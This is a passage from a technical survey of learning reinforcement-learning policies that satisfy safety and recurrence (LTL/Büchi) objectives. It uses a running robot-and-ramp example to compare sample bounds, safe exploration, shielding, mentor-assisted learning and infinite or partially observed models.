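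Yang and colleagues extend the example to every LTL objective that no fixed number of steps can decide. Every such objective has a loop with a definite verdict if the run repeats it forever, but after any number of rounds some continuation still leads to the opposite verdict. They put this loop in the room and let the two buttons lead to the two verdicts. "Never enter the Pit", "reach the Dock" and "keep returning to the Dock" are all such objectives. Their definition lets the number of samples depend on the size of the model, $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the formula, but not on the transition probabilities. The result also covers learners that can try any action in any state of a simulator.

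The objectives that can be learned from samples are exactly those decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "stay safe for 100 steps". Suppose a robot will use some action 100 times, and 5,841 trials of it have gone without an accident. If the accident probability per use is at most 0.000513, the total risk over 100 uses is at most 5%. If it is higher, the trials would have shown an accident with probability at least 95%. So 5,841 trials are enough whatever the true probability is. The same argument requires about 58,000 trials for 1,000 uses, and no number of trials is enough for endless use.

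Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion for safety and trace it to a lack of robustness. Suppose a robot can use two ramps, one that never drops it and one that drops it once in a billion crossings. Swapping the ramps' drop probabilities changes each by only a billionth, but a robot that always uses the first ramp goes from never falling to almost surely falling eventually. Discounted rewards change only slightly when the probabilities do, because an accident in the distant future hardly affects them. Alur and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no step-by-step translation of safety into discounted rewards constructed without the transition probabilities can guarantee that every nearly optimal policy for the reward yields a nearly optimal policy for safety.

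The effect also appears in experiments. Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on the two-button example, with values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

### Recovering the end components

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) show in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* that a learner can do without the complete support if it recovers the maximal end components (MECs) and a small loss $\varepsilon$ in the probability of success is acceptable.

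Their objective is to maximize the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting a second set infinitely often with at least a given probability. The second set can express safety. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads with equal probability to a goal or to an unsafe state. If it must remain safe with probability at least 0.9, the best plan is to gamble with probability 0.2. No memoryless policy can do this, because a robot with a fixed positive chance of gambling at every step almost surely gambles eventually. The robot has to toss a biased coin once, at the start, and keep to the result.

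For the original robot, one set is enough. The Pit has no exit, so the probability of visiting the Dock infinitely often already covers both demands. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample every pair of a state and an action $N$ times and record which transitions occur.
2. Compute the MECs of the recorded graph.
3. Collapse each MEC into a single state. Its actions are the ones that may leave the MEC, plus an extra action "stay". Staying ends the run, and this counts as success if the MEC contains a goal state.
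4. Use the same samples to find a policy that reaches success with nearly the highest probability, and translate it back. "Stay" becomes a random choice among the actions of the MEC.

In the robot example, the Dock, Corridor and Ramp become one state with the actions "shortcut", "jump" and "stay". The best policy enters this state from the Lobby and stays there. In the original model, this corresponds to the random policy that almost surely keeps returning to the Dock.

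Step 2 can go wrong in two ways. If the samples miss a transition inside a MEC, the learner may split the MEC or lose part of it, and so overlook a way to win. If they miss a transition that leads out of the MEC, the learner may include an action that doesn't belong in it. The second mistake is more dangerous, as in the earlier example of a MEC that wrongly includes "jump".

Wagner and colleagues bound the two risks separately. Let $n$ be the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. Let $p$ be the smallest positive probability of a transition inside a MEC. Let $B$ be the transient time, which is the longest mean time that any pure memoryless policy takes, from any state, to reach a state that it will keep revisiting forever. Their Lemma 10 states that the recorded graph has exactly the right MECs with probability at least

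$$1 - n^2 m\, e^{-Np} - n m\, e^{-N/B}.$$

The rarest transition inside the robot's large MEC is the one from "fast" to the Ramp, so $p = 0.1$. The policy that always drives fast and always jumps takes the longest to settle. It jumps about once every 21 steps and falls once in 100 jumps, so it takes an average of 2,101 steps to get from the Lobby to the Pit. There are eight different actions if the loops in the Storeroom and the Pit also count as "wait". If the owner allows a 5% risk and splits it equally between the two terms, the first requires about 94 samples of each pair and the second about 16,000.

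The second number is far too high for this robot. The proof uses the transient time to show that the exits the learner must detect can't be too rare. If such an exit had a probability below $1/B$, a policy that kept returning to try it would take longer than $B$ steps to settle. This gives a worst-case exit probability of $1/2101$, but the actual probability of a fall is 0.01, which is 21 times higher. The factor of 21 comes from the driving between jumps, which the simulator can skip by starting each trial on the Ramp. The lemma also allows for 48 exits, although the robot has only three: "enter", "shortcut" and "jump". For this robot, 299 samples of each pair are enough to recover the MECs with 95% confidence, because every other mistake is far less likely than missing the fall.

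An owner who knows only $B$ can't use this, and one who knows that $p_{\min}$ is 0.01 would do better using that. The bound with $B$ is more useful when a very rare transition lies outside all the MECs. Suppose the Lobby door opened onto the Storeroom once in a million attempts. Then $p_{\min}$ would be one in a million, but $p$ would still be 0.1 and $B$ would hardly change. The samples would probably miss this transition, but the MECs would still be right. The robot passes through that door only once, so its probability of ending up in the Storeroom is about two in a million.

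This is why the method can ignore some rare transitions, and why its guarantee includes an $\varepsilon$. In the variant with the faulty door, the Lobby isn't in the winning region, but an owner who has only the correct MECs would not notice. To guarantee success with probability one, the owner must also know every possible outcome of the actions the robot will use on the way to its MEC.

### The price of recurrence

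By Theorem 12 of Wagner and colleagues, the whole algorithm needs about

$$\frac1p + \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples of each pair, leaving out constants and logarithms. For the robot with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the first term is 10 and the second is about 840,000.

A second theorem shows that the term $1/p$ is unavoidable, using an example in which the robot must choose between two buildings. In the first, the robot ends up either at a dock forever or in a storeroom forever, with equal probability. In the second, it visits a dock once and then stands before a door that leads back to the dock and opens with probability $\beta$ on each attempt. If $\beta$ is zero, the first building is the better choice, and the robot wins with probability one half. If $\beta$ is positive, however small, the robot wins with probability one by choosing the second. Every policy settles within two steps, so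 knowing $B$ doesn't help determine $\beta$. The robot can only tell the two cases apart by trying the door about $1/\beta$ times.

A learner that maximizes average reward doesn't have this difficulty. If the door opens once in a million attempts, the robot spends about a millionth of its time at the dock, which is almost as bad as never getting there. The gamble has the higher average whether the door opens this rarely or never, so the learner doesn't need to find out whether it can open. The term $1/p$ therefore arises because the objective counts extremely rare visits as a complete success.

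The lower bound holds for any algorithm that comes within 1/8 of the best possible result with probability at least 3/4 on every model in a certain family. Another family shows that $B/\varepsilon^2$ samples are also necessary. So, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better in general with the same information.

If the owner has no value for $B$, the algorithm can guess one. After $N$ samples of each pair, it assumes a transient time of $N^{1/4}$ and aims for an error of $N^{-1/4}$. Eventually the guess is high enough, and from then on the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so the policies almost surely converge to the best possible result by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma. For the robot, the guess reaches 2,101 only after about 19 trillion samples of each pair. The algorithm may return good policies long before that, but it cannot confirm that they are good.

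### What earlier methods had to know

These results belong to work on statistical model checking, in which a program checks a specification by simulating runs instead of computing with a complete model. For a fixed policy and a task that ends, 738 simulated runs are enough to estimate the probability of success to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the model. An endless task is harder because the program must also decide when it has simulated enough of a run to judge its long-term behaviour. Daca and colleagues (2017), whom Perez and colleagues quote, wrote that "some information about the Markov chain is necessary" for any statistical guarantee.

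According to Perez and colleagues, Fu and Topcu introduced a PAC algorithm for LTL in 2014 that learns from simulated runs but requires the graph of possible transitions. Given that graph, samples help only where the best probability of success is below one, as on the icy Ramp. In the same year, Brázdil and colleagues introduced a method that requires $p_{\min}$ instead of the graph. It covers the probability of reaching a target, and they describe how to extend it to LTL. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) also use $p_{\min}$, and their algorithm can stop at any time and report a bound on how far its policy is from the best. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound can be as large as 1, which holds for any policy.

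Perez and colleagues use a time instead of a probability, the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$. Under any pure memoryless policy, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of $T$ steps has entered a set of states that it can't leave and visited each of them twice. The run has then already visited every state it will visit from that point on. For the robot and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $T$ is about 6,300, again because of the policy that always drives fast and jumps.

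Their algorithm needs only runs from the starting state, whereas the method of Wagner and colleagues must be able to sample any state. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has sampled the pair $k$ times, and assumes that every unknown pair guarantees success. The best policy for this optimistic model heads for unknown pairs, so the algorithm explores where it still lacks data. When the current policy can meet only known pairs within $T$ steps, the algorithm returns that policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned policy's chance of success is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best.

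With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula for $k$ gives about two trillion samples per pair for the robot, and the policy might still fall short of the best by 0.3. If the owner knows only $p_{\min}$, the paper's bound on $T$ is about $4 \times 10^{13}$ steps, so $k$ is even larger. These figures are very pessimistic. In a test on a small grid with 12 states in the product and $T=19$, the algorithm took about 40 minutes with the prescribed $k$, and every observed run ended with an optimal policy. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller $k$ was usually enough.

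The method of Voloshin and colleagues requires $p_{\min}$ as well as the simulator described earlier. The table compares the methods for an MDP with $n$ states and $m$ actions. The sample counts omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Must know in advance | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Topcu | graph of possible transitions | runs |
| Brázdil and colleagues | $p_{\min}$ | runs |
| Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger | $p_{\min}$ | runs |
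| Voloshin and colleagues | $p_{\min}$ | $1/p_{\min} + n^2B/\varepsilon^4$ per pair |
| Perez and colleagues | recurrence time $T$ | $n^3 m T^3/\varepsilon^4$ in total, from runs |
| Wagner and colleagues | transient time $B$, and $p$ to know when to stop | $1/p + B/\varepsilon^2$ per pair |

### Guessing the bound in stages

A learner that knows none of these quantities can still find an optimal policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents a staged algorithm for reaching a target. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that $p_{\min}$ is at least $2^{-k}$ and simulates enough runs that, if the assumption holds, its policy is within $2^{-k}$ of the best with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.

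A simulated run can get stuck in an end component and never reach the target, so the algorithm has to detect this. It looks for an end component in the transitions recorded so far, and accepts a candidate once it has tried each of the candidate's actions often enough. The required number of trials per action is the one from the start of this section, with the current guess in place of $p$. At 95% confidence, an action needs five trials without an exit in stage 1 and 382 in stage 7. In early stages, the algorithm can therefore easily mistake an action that rarely leaves the component for one that never does.

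The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each state using the method of Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger. It lowers each estimated transition probability by a margin of error, then counts the leftover probability as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound. After 10,000 jumps with 100 falls, the margin at 95% confidence is about 0.014, so the chance that a jump reaches the Dock lies between 0.976 and 1. These bounds alone don't rule out the possibility that jumps never fail. A single recorded fall is enough to rule it out, and the algorithm detects end components from recorded transitions, not from the estimated probabilities.

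The algorithm eventually finds exactly optimal policies because there are only finitely many pure memoryless policies. This leaves a gap between the best value and the next best, so any policy whose value is closer to the best than this gap must be optimal. For example, suppose the task is to reach the Dock once from the Lobby. Driving slowly succeeds with probability 1. The next best policy, which drives fast and jumps if it lands on the Ramp, succeeds with probability 0.999. The guess for $p_{\min}$ is valid from stage 7, and from stage 10 the error is smaller than the gap of 0.001. From then on, the failure probabilities add up to at most $\tfrac1{1024}+\tfrac1{2048}+\dots = \tfrac1{512}$. Because this sum is finite, the algorithm almost surely makes only finitely many mistakes, and after the last one it returns only optimal policies.

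This is stronger than convergence of the values, which would allow every policy to be slightly worse than the best. Palasamudram and colleagues also give a general lower bound on the gap in terms of the numbers of states and actions and the denominators of the probabilities. This bound is extremely small, so for the robot it would guarantee optimal policies only from about stage 746.

The team tested a modified version of the algorithm on nine standard models, with ten trials each. The median stage at which policy quality stopped changing was stage 2. In one model, the lower and upper bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm found a good policy long before the bounds provided evidence of its quality.

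Palasamudram and colleagues argue that an algorithm for reaching a target also yields one for every LTL objective. This is true for the robot. In the construction described earlier, each visit to the Dock ends the run successfully with a small probability, and a memoryless policy that almost surely reaches such an ending also keeps returning to the Dock almost surely if the run continues. But when the best probability of success is below one, the construction ranks policies correctly only if the probability of ending the run is small enough. Alur and colleagues point out that this threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the learner would have to guess it in stages as well.

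As with the average-reward method of Le, Wagner and colleagues, an owner who stops the algorithm can't tell whether it has already made its last mistake.

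## Can the agent find the missing structure by acting, without disaster?

In a simulator, 299 jumps reveal the fall with probability 95%. Without a simulator, the robot has to learn on the real Ramp, where it discovers the fall by landing in the Pit. If it sets out to make 299 jumps there, it lands in the Pit with probability 95%.

### Why the robot can't both try and promise

Suppose the robot stands on the icy Ramp. It knows that "back" leaves it where it is, but nothing about "jump". In one possible world, every jump reaches the Dock, and the robot can then keep returning there by driving slowly. In another, every jump ends in the Pit. The robot observes the same things in both worlds until it jumps, so under any given policy, its probability $q$ of ever jumping is the same in both.

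In the harsh world, the robot has an accident with probability $q$. In the kind world, it fails to reach the Dock with probability $1-q$. A robot that is almost surely safe in the harsh world has $q=0$, so it never reaches the Dock in the kind world, where a single jump would have been enough. Requiring only probabilities close to one doesn't help, because the two failure probabilities add up to one and so can't both be below one half. If a jump in the harsh world fails only once in a hundred attempts, the accident probability is still at least $q/100$, so almost-sure safety still requires $q=0$.

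The robot can't win in the harsh world, but the difficulty remains even when every possible world has a way to win. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The winning action differs between the two possible worlds, and the agent can't undo its first choice, so in at least one of the worlds it wins with probability at most one half.

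This argument holds unless the agent can undo the damage or has something that links the untried action to evidence it can get without taking that action.

### If someone can repair the damage

Suppose staff can lift a fallen robot out of the Pit and put it wherever they like. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, let an agent learn from a damage signal $d$, which is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. Their barrier function $B(s,a)$ is 0 if some policy can avoid all damage after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $-\infty$ if every policy has a positive probability of damage. The algorithm starts with 0 everywhere. After each sampled transition to a state $s'$, it updates

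$$B(s,a) \leftarrow B(s,a) + \log(1-d) + \max_{a'} B(s',a').$$

Since $\log 0 = -\infty$, a single damage signal permanently marks the state-action pair. The update also marks any pair that has led to a state where every action is already marked. It thus applies the first step of the winning-region algorithm to transitions as the agent observes them. The update never marks a safe pair, and the agent never samples a marked pair again.

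Theorem 7 gives a finite bound on the expected number of samples the algorithm needs to mark every unsafe pair. The bound is proportional to $1/p_{\min}$ and grows with the number of pairs and the longest delay between an unsafe action and its damage. If the robot samples its ten pairs uniformly, it needs about 1,000 samples on average, including 100 jumps, and it falls exactly once. From then on, every policy that uses only unmarked pairs is safe with probability one.

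The learner can't tell when it has reached that point, although a known $p_{\min}$ lets it stop with confidence $1-\delta$. The result also covers only avoiding damage. In a simulated room with an obstacle, the team first trained the barrier for two million episodes, each ending in a collision or after 100 steps. A learner that then used only unmarked actions reached its goal in all 100 trials at every stage of training. A learner without the barrier succeeded in 49 of 100 trials, both after 20,000 and after 50,000 episodes. This comparison doesn't count the collisions during the barrier's two million training episodes.

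*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) lets the barrier depend on how many units of damage the agent can still take. A robot that can survive three falls may jump until it has fallen three times and must then stop. It never falls more than three times in a run, although any jump may cause a fall.

### Going only where there is a way back

If nobody can rescue the agent, it has to judge whether an action is safe before taking it. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the agent a belief, a probability distribution over possible models that it updates as it observes the world. The agent may follow an exploration plan only if its probability of returning home when recalled, averaged over the belief, is at least a chosen safety level.

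A single return policy has to work for all the models. A separate way back in each model isn't enough, because the agent may not know which one to take. Averaging the models first doesn't work either. Suppose the door behind the robot is permanently locked with probability one half. In the average model, each attempt opens the door with probability one half, so a robot that keeps trying almost surely gets home, whereas in reality it gets home with probability one half.

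Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a plan with the required safety level exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate that it can compute efficiently. The estimate is based on the average model, with a penalty for uncertainty subtracted each time the agent uses a transition. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt. In the average model, the agent needs two attempts on average, so the estimated chance of getting home is $1 - 2\times 0.5 = 0$, although the true chance is 0.5. The estimate is never too high, but it can rule out plans that are safe enough.

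In a simulation using Mars terrain data, a rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so craters were traps. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety level soon got stuck in a crater, so some caution helped it learn more. A constraint of 0.98 on the average model did no better than no constraint. At level 1, safe exploration was impossible. Any lower level limits only the risk of each plan, and the rover makes a new plan after every step, so the risks can add up over an endless run. This limit also depends on the rover's belief about its environment being right.

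In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) aim for safety over the whole run. Their agent starts with a set of state-action pairs known to be safe. The set is closed, and the agent can travel between any two of its states without leaving it, so the set is a safe end component. The agent tries to enlarge this set without ever taking an action whose safety it hasn't established.

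It does so by analogy. For any two state-action pairs, the agent knows how their outcomes correspond and has an upper bound on the total difference between the probabilities of corresponding outcomes. Suppose the robot's safe set includes a practice ramp, with a soft mat where the Pit would be, on which it can jump as often as it likes. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, the method counts two pairs as sufficiently similar only if they differ by at most $p_{\min}/4 = 0.0025$ in total. A practice ramp on which the robot never falls would differ by 0.02 from a real Ramp on which it falls once in a hundred jumps, so if the two ramps are within the limit, either both are harmless or neither is. If the robot makes 299 practice jumps without a fall, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the real Ramp is harmless. A single fall onto the mat shows that a real jump can end in the Pit.

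The algorithm first computes an optimistic plan for earning reward. If everything the plan might visit lies in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise the agent explores inside the safe set, choosing state-action pairs from which it could learn whether the next step of the plan is safe. It adds an action to the set only when it has established a safe way back from every possible outcome.

According to their Theorem 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the agent never takes a dangerous action in its infinite run. A polynomial also bounds the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. The $\delta$ accounts for the chance that the agent draws wrong conclusions from its data. If its conclusions are correct, it stays safe forever.

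The team tested the algorithm on a grid of islands and a platform game. It reached no unsafe state in either. Three standard learners, which also used the analogies but had no safety rule, reached unsafe states an average of 85 to 5,016 times in the grid and 83 to 768 times in the game.

### Knowledge of the dangerous part

An owner may know the dangers but not the rewards, as when a building's plans show every ramp and pit but not where parcels will turn up. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the agent an abstract model that leaves out everything irrelevant to safety. If the abstraction merges two states, every action must have the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each abstract state. A policy computed on the abstract model therefore has the same expected cost in the real world, whatever the unknown transitions are.

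The constraint limits expected cost over a fixed number of steps. If the limit is zero, the policy almost surely incurs no cost in those steps, because costs can't be negative. If the limit is positive, accidents are still possible.

The abstract policy can't respond to parcels, so it may collect too little reward. The agent also computes a policy for the full model from its data, but uses it only if the expected cost stays within the limit in every model that fits the data. One version plans with a stricter limit until its policy passes this test. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never uses a policy that exceeds the limit. In the two test problems where the abstraction left something out, only this version of AlwaysSafe reached the best possible reward. In a third problem, an optimistic learner without the abstract model exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes.

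An owner without such a model may have data from a simulator or from earlier runs. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to compute an interval for each transition probability. The intervals define a robust MDP that contains the true model with a chosen confidence. A shield built from this robust MDP keeps the probability of an accident within a bound even if an adversary picks the probabilities from the intervals.

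The shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of an accident that it still allows. Before each step, the agent chooses its action, possibly at random, and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The worst-case average of these new budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk the agent can guarantee there.

This avoids the difficulty that Heck and colleagues illustrated with a coin toss and two rooms, each with a fatal action. Their shield had no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. Here the agent must commit before the toss. With a budget of one half, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and may then take the fatal action only in the left room.

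By Theorem 1, every policy the shield allows respects the bound in the robust MDP. By Theorem 2, for every policy that respects the bound, the shield allows one that earns almost as much reward, or just as much if the shield uses the exact lowest risks. With the chosen confidence, the safety guarantee also holds in the true model, and the possible loss of reward shrinks as the intervals narrow.

Suppose ten of 1,000 sampled jumps ended in the Pit. The estimated probability of a fall is 1%, but a 95% interval extends to about 1.8%. If the robot is on the Ramp with a budget of 5%, a shield that uses the estimate allows five jumps, while the robust shield allows only two. If the true probability is 1.8%, five jumps carry an 8.7% risk of a fall.

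Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built from point estimates with robust shields on two versions each of a streaming problem, a grid and a Pacman game. The point-estimate shields often broke the safety requirement when data were scarce. The robust shields met it throughout but earned less reward at first, and with too few samples the team sometimes couldn't construct one. Each safety figure came from only 15 evaluation episodes per training run, so the tests could have missed small violations.

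The same method can require zero risk, but then the owner also needs the graph of possible transitions or a known $p_{\min}$, because an interval alone can't rule out a transition to the Pit.

### Asking someone who knows

If a mentor takes only safe actions, the robot can learn that "slow" is safe by seeing the mentor choose it once. Without further assumptions, the robot could not prove this from its own slow drives, however many succeeded.

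In a small model, the robot needs very little help. Suppose a mentor follows a pure memoryless policy that almost surely keeps returning to the Dock. The first time the robot visits each state, it asks the mentor what to do, and it repeats that action on every later visit. It asks at most six questions. Because it follows the mentor's policy from the first step, it has the full guarantee without any model, but it never does better than the mentor.

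In a very large model, the agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to decide when a mentor's earlier advice still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this can be impossible. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on only a vanishing fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is always safe.

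They therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They also assume that advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking $a$ in $s$, and $\pi$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$

$$|\mu(s,\pi(s)) - \mu(s,\pi(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

At each step, the agent predicts the mentor's action. It follows the prediction if the mentor has already given that answer in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that, for a run of $T$ steps with states described by $n$ numbers, the agent's expected extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million steps,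 this is about 100,000 questions for $n=2$ and more than 500,000 for $n=10$.

The risk approaches zero as the planned length of the run grows, but it is positive for any particular length, so the result does not establish almost-sure safety on an endless run. The 2025 paper also proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

An agent can sometimes surpass its mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) considered environments with traps, finitely many states and finitely many possible models. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has a positive probability of choosing the best one, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible as the discount factor approaches one. For example, a mentor who usually drives slowly but sometimes drives fast would show the robot that fast driving is safe.

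### From staying safe to returning

The table compares what these methods promise.

| What the agent relies on | Safety | Goal or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable damage | almost sure after an unknown, finite number of samples | nothing about returning to a goal |
| Belief over models | chosen probability of a way back, for each plan | one return home |
| Safe starting set and analogies | whole run, with confidence $1-\delta$ | nearly the best discounted reward |
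| Known model of the dangers | expected cost within a limit, with confidence $1-\delta$ when using learned policies | reward over a fixed number of steps |
| Earlier data | accident probability within a bound, with chosen confidence | nearly the best reward, given enough data |
| Mentor, many states | expected extra risk goes to zero as the planned run grows | average reward close to the mentor's |

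None of these theorems guarantees that the agent will visit a goal infinitely often. For the method with analogies, the theory of end components can supply that guarantee. Roderick and colleagues prove that, unless the data are misleading, the agent's safe set always remains an end component. If the set contains the Dock, the robot can therefore regularly explore at random inside the set, as it would in a known good end component. With confidence $1-\delta$, it then stays safe on the whole run and almost surely keeps returning to the Dock, even while it is still learning.

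If the starting set contains the Dock, the robot can get the guarantee without the $\delta$ by never leaving that set. With only "go" and "slow", it returns every 3 steps on average. Finding out whether "fast" is safe could reduce this to 2.25 steps, but the robot must accept a small risk that its evidence is misleading. If the starting set doesn't contain the Dock, the robot must accept such a risk to reach its goal at all, unless someone who knows the way can show the robot.

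## What if the agent's world is not a fixed, finite, fully observed model?

So far, the robot's model has had six states, the robot has always known which state it is in, and the transition probabilities have never changed. Real floors are continuous, real sensors fail and real gears wear out. The end-component argument assumes that the model is finite, fully observed and fixed, and it can fail when any one of these assumptions is false.

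### Probabilities that drift

Suppose wear makes the slow gear less reliable over time, so that the $n$-th slow drive succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, and the robot has no other way to reach the Dock. Each drive still has a positive chance of success, so the support never changes, and the Dock and the Corridor still look like a good end component. But the expected number of successes over the infinite run is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=1$, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, the robot almost surely reaches the Dock only finitely often.

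If the probability of success declines more slowly, the robot can still return infinitely often. For example, if the $n$-th drive succeeds with probability $1/n$, independently of the others, the probabilities have an infinite sum and the robot almost surely keeps returning, although it averages only about 14 returns in its first million drives. The same decline is too fast if the robot has to get through two doors in a row to return. If each door opens independently with probability $1/k$ in the $k$-th round, the round succeeds with probability $1/k^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the robot almost surely stops returning at some point.

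The earlier proofs still work if every transition on a path of $n$ steps keeps a probability of at least some constant $p > 0$, because each attempt then succeeds with probability at least $p^n$, which doesn't shrink over time. The probabilities may change in any way above that bound, even if an adversary chooses them. A robot that keeps exploring a good end component therefore still has its guarantee, although its old estimates become misleading.

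Past data can't establish such a bound, because a gear that has worked half the time for a thousand drives may start to wear out tomorrow. The owner needs another reason to believe the bound, such as a maintenance plan that replaces the gear before its success rate falls below 10%. Safety also requires that impossible transitions stay impossible. If a railing rusts until it can break, a transition that used to have probability zero enters the support of the transition distribution.

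### Infinitely many states

Now suppose the probabilities are fixed but the Corridor has no end. Its tiles are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the Dock is tile 0. From the Dock the robot moves to tile 1. On every other tile, a draught pushes it one tile away from the Dock with probability 0.6 and one tile closer with probability 0.4. The robot cannot leave this set of states, and every state can reach every other, so the set meets both conditions for an end component. Yet the probability that the robot ever gets back to the Dock from tile 1 is only $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. The robot almost surely returns to the Dock only finitely many times, and it visits the Dock three times on average, counting the start.

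If both probabilities were 0.5, the robot would almost surely return infinitely often. The support is the same in both cases, so in an infinite model it no longer determines whether the robot almost surely keeps returning. The finite proof relied on every state having a path to the goal of at most $n$ steps, but here the path gets longer as the robot drifts away.

An infinite choice of actions causes a different problem. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that amounts to a Dock with infinitely many round trips. Trip $i$ brings the robot back with probability $1-2^{-i}$ and otherwise ends in the Pit. Every trip carries some risk, so no policy wins almost surely. But if the robot takes trip 8 first, then trip 9, and so on, its total risk is at most $2^{-7}$, or less than 0.8%, and it can make the risk arbitrarily small by starting with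 a later trip. In a finite MDP, if policies can make the risk arbitrarily small, then some policy wins almost surely.

The robot also needs unlimited memory here. With finite memory, it has only finitely many ways of choosing its next trip, so its risk per trip never falls below some positive number, and it almost surely ends in the Pit. With unlimited memory, the robot's successful runs don't settle in an end component. They visit the Dock infinitely often but take each trip at most once, so they use no action infinitely often.

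In another example, the robot has to keep its total risk of ruin small while its probabilities of reaching the goal sum to infinity. Option $i$ leads to the goal with probability $2^{-i}$, to ruin with probability $3^{-i}$, and otherwise back to the choice. A robot that uses each option once takes little risk but almost surely reaches the goal only finitely often. If it uses option $i$ $2^i$ times before moving on, each block contributes about one expected visit to the goal and a risk of at most $(2/3)^i$. Starting with option 15 keeps the total risk below 0.7%, and almost all runs that survive visit the goal infinitely often.

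In both examples, a counter of the steps taken so far is enough memory. In 1979 T. P. Hill asked whether this is true for every countably infinite MDP. Kiefer and colleagues answer no with a model in which the agent can win with probability arbitrarily close to one, but wins with probability zero if it considers only its state and the step count. Adding one bit of memory to the step count is always enough to get as close to the best probability as desired. In their model, the bit records whether the agent has already reached a goal in the current part of the model, so that it can stop taking risks until the next part. The agent needs this memory only when no policy attains the best probability. If some policy wins almost surely, a memoryless one does too.

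### Dividing a continuous floor into cells

A real robot's position is a point on a continuous floor. To apply the algorithms, a designer can divide the floor into finitely many cells and treat each cell as a state. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes the general requirement, which is that the smaller model must conservatively approximate the behaviour of the original. For safety with a Büchi objective, three conditions are enough:

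- A cell counts as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe, and as a goal only if every point in it is a goal.
- If an action can lead from any point of a cell to another cell, the model contains that transition.
- The model counts a transition as certain to be available only if its probability has a single positive lower bound for all points of the cell.

The last condition is easy to miss. Suppose a drive that starts $x$ metres from a wall succeeds with probability $x$, and the cell contains all distances between 0 and 1. The drive can succeed from every point in the cell. But if the robot starts half a metre from the wall and each failure halves its distance, its chances of success on successive drives are $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18$ and so on, as with the worn gear.

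The result is an interval MDP. The true probability of a transition depends on the robot's exact position in the cell, and therefore possibly on its whole history, so the analysis lets an adversary choose it. Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský (2022), in *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, compute the lowest and highest probabilities of meeting an objective in such a model by treating it as a stochastic game. They extend Dutreix and Coogan's work on models without choices of action. A policy that wins the game almost surely also meets the objective almost surely on the real floor, because every real position corresponds to a choice the adversary could have made.

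If the robot can't win the game, the cells may be too large. Suppose slow driving is dangerous only within ten centimetres of an unfenced edge. A model with one cell for the whole Corridor contains a transition from "slow" to the Pit, so the algorithm deletes "slow" everywhere. If the strip along the edge has its own cell, the algorithm can keep "slow" in the rest of the Corridor, provided the robot can stay out of the strip. The 2008 framework automates this refinement. It starts with a coarse model, checks whether each apparent failure is possible in the original system, and refines the model when it isn't.

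### When the robot can't see its state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives signals that may reveal only part of the state. The obvious approach is to track the set of states the agent might be in. The robot's model has 63 nonempty sets of states, and a model with 30 states has over a billion. This growth is the source of the exponential complexity.

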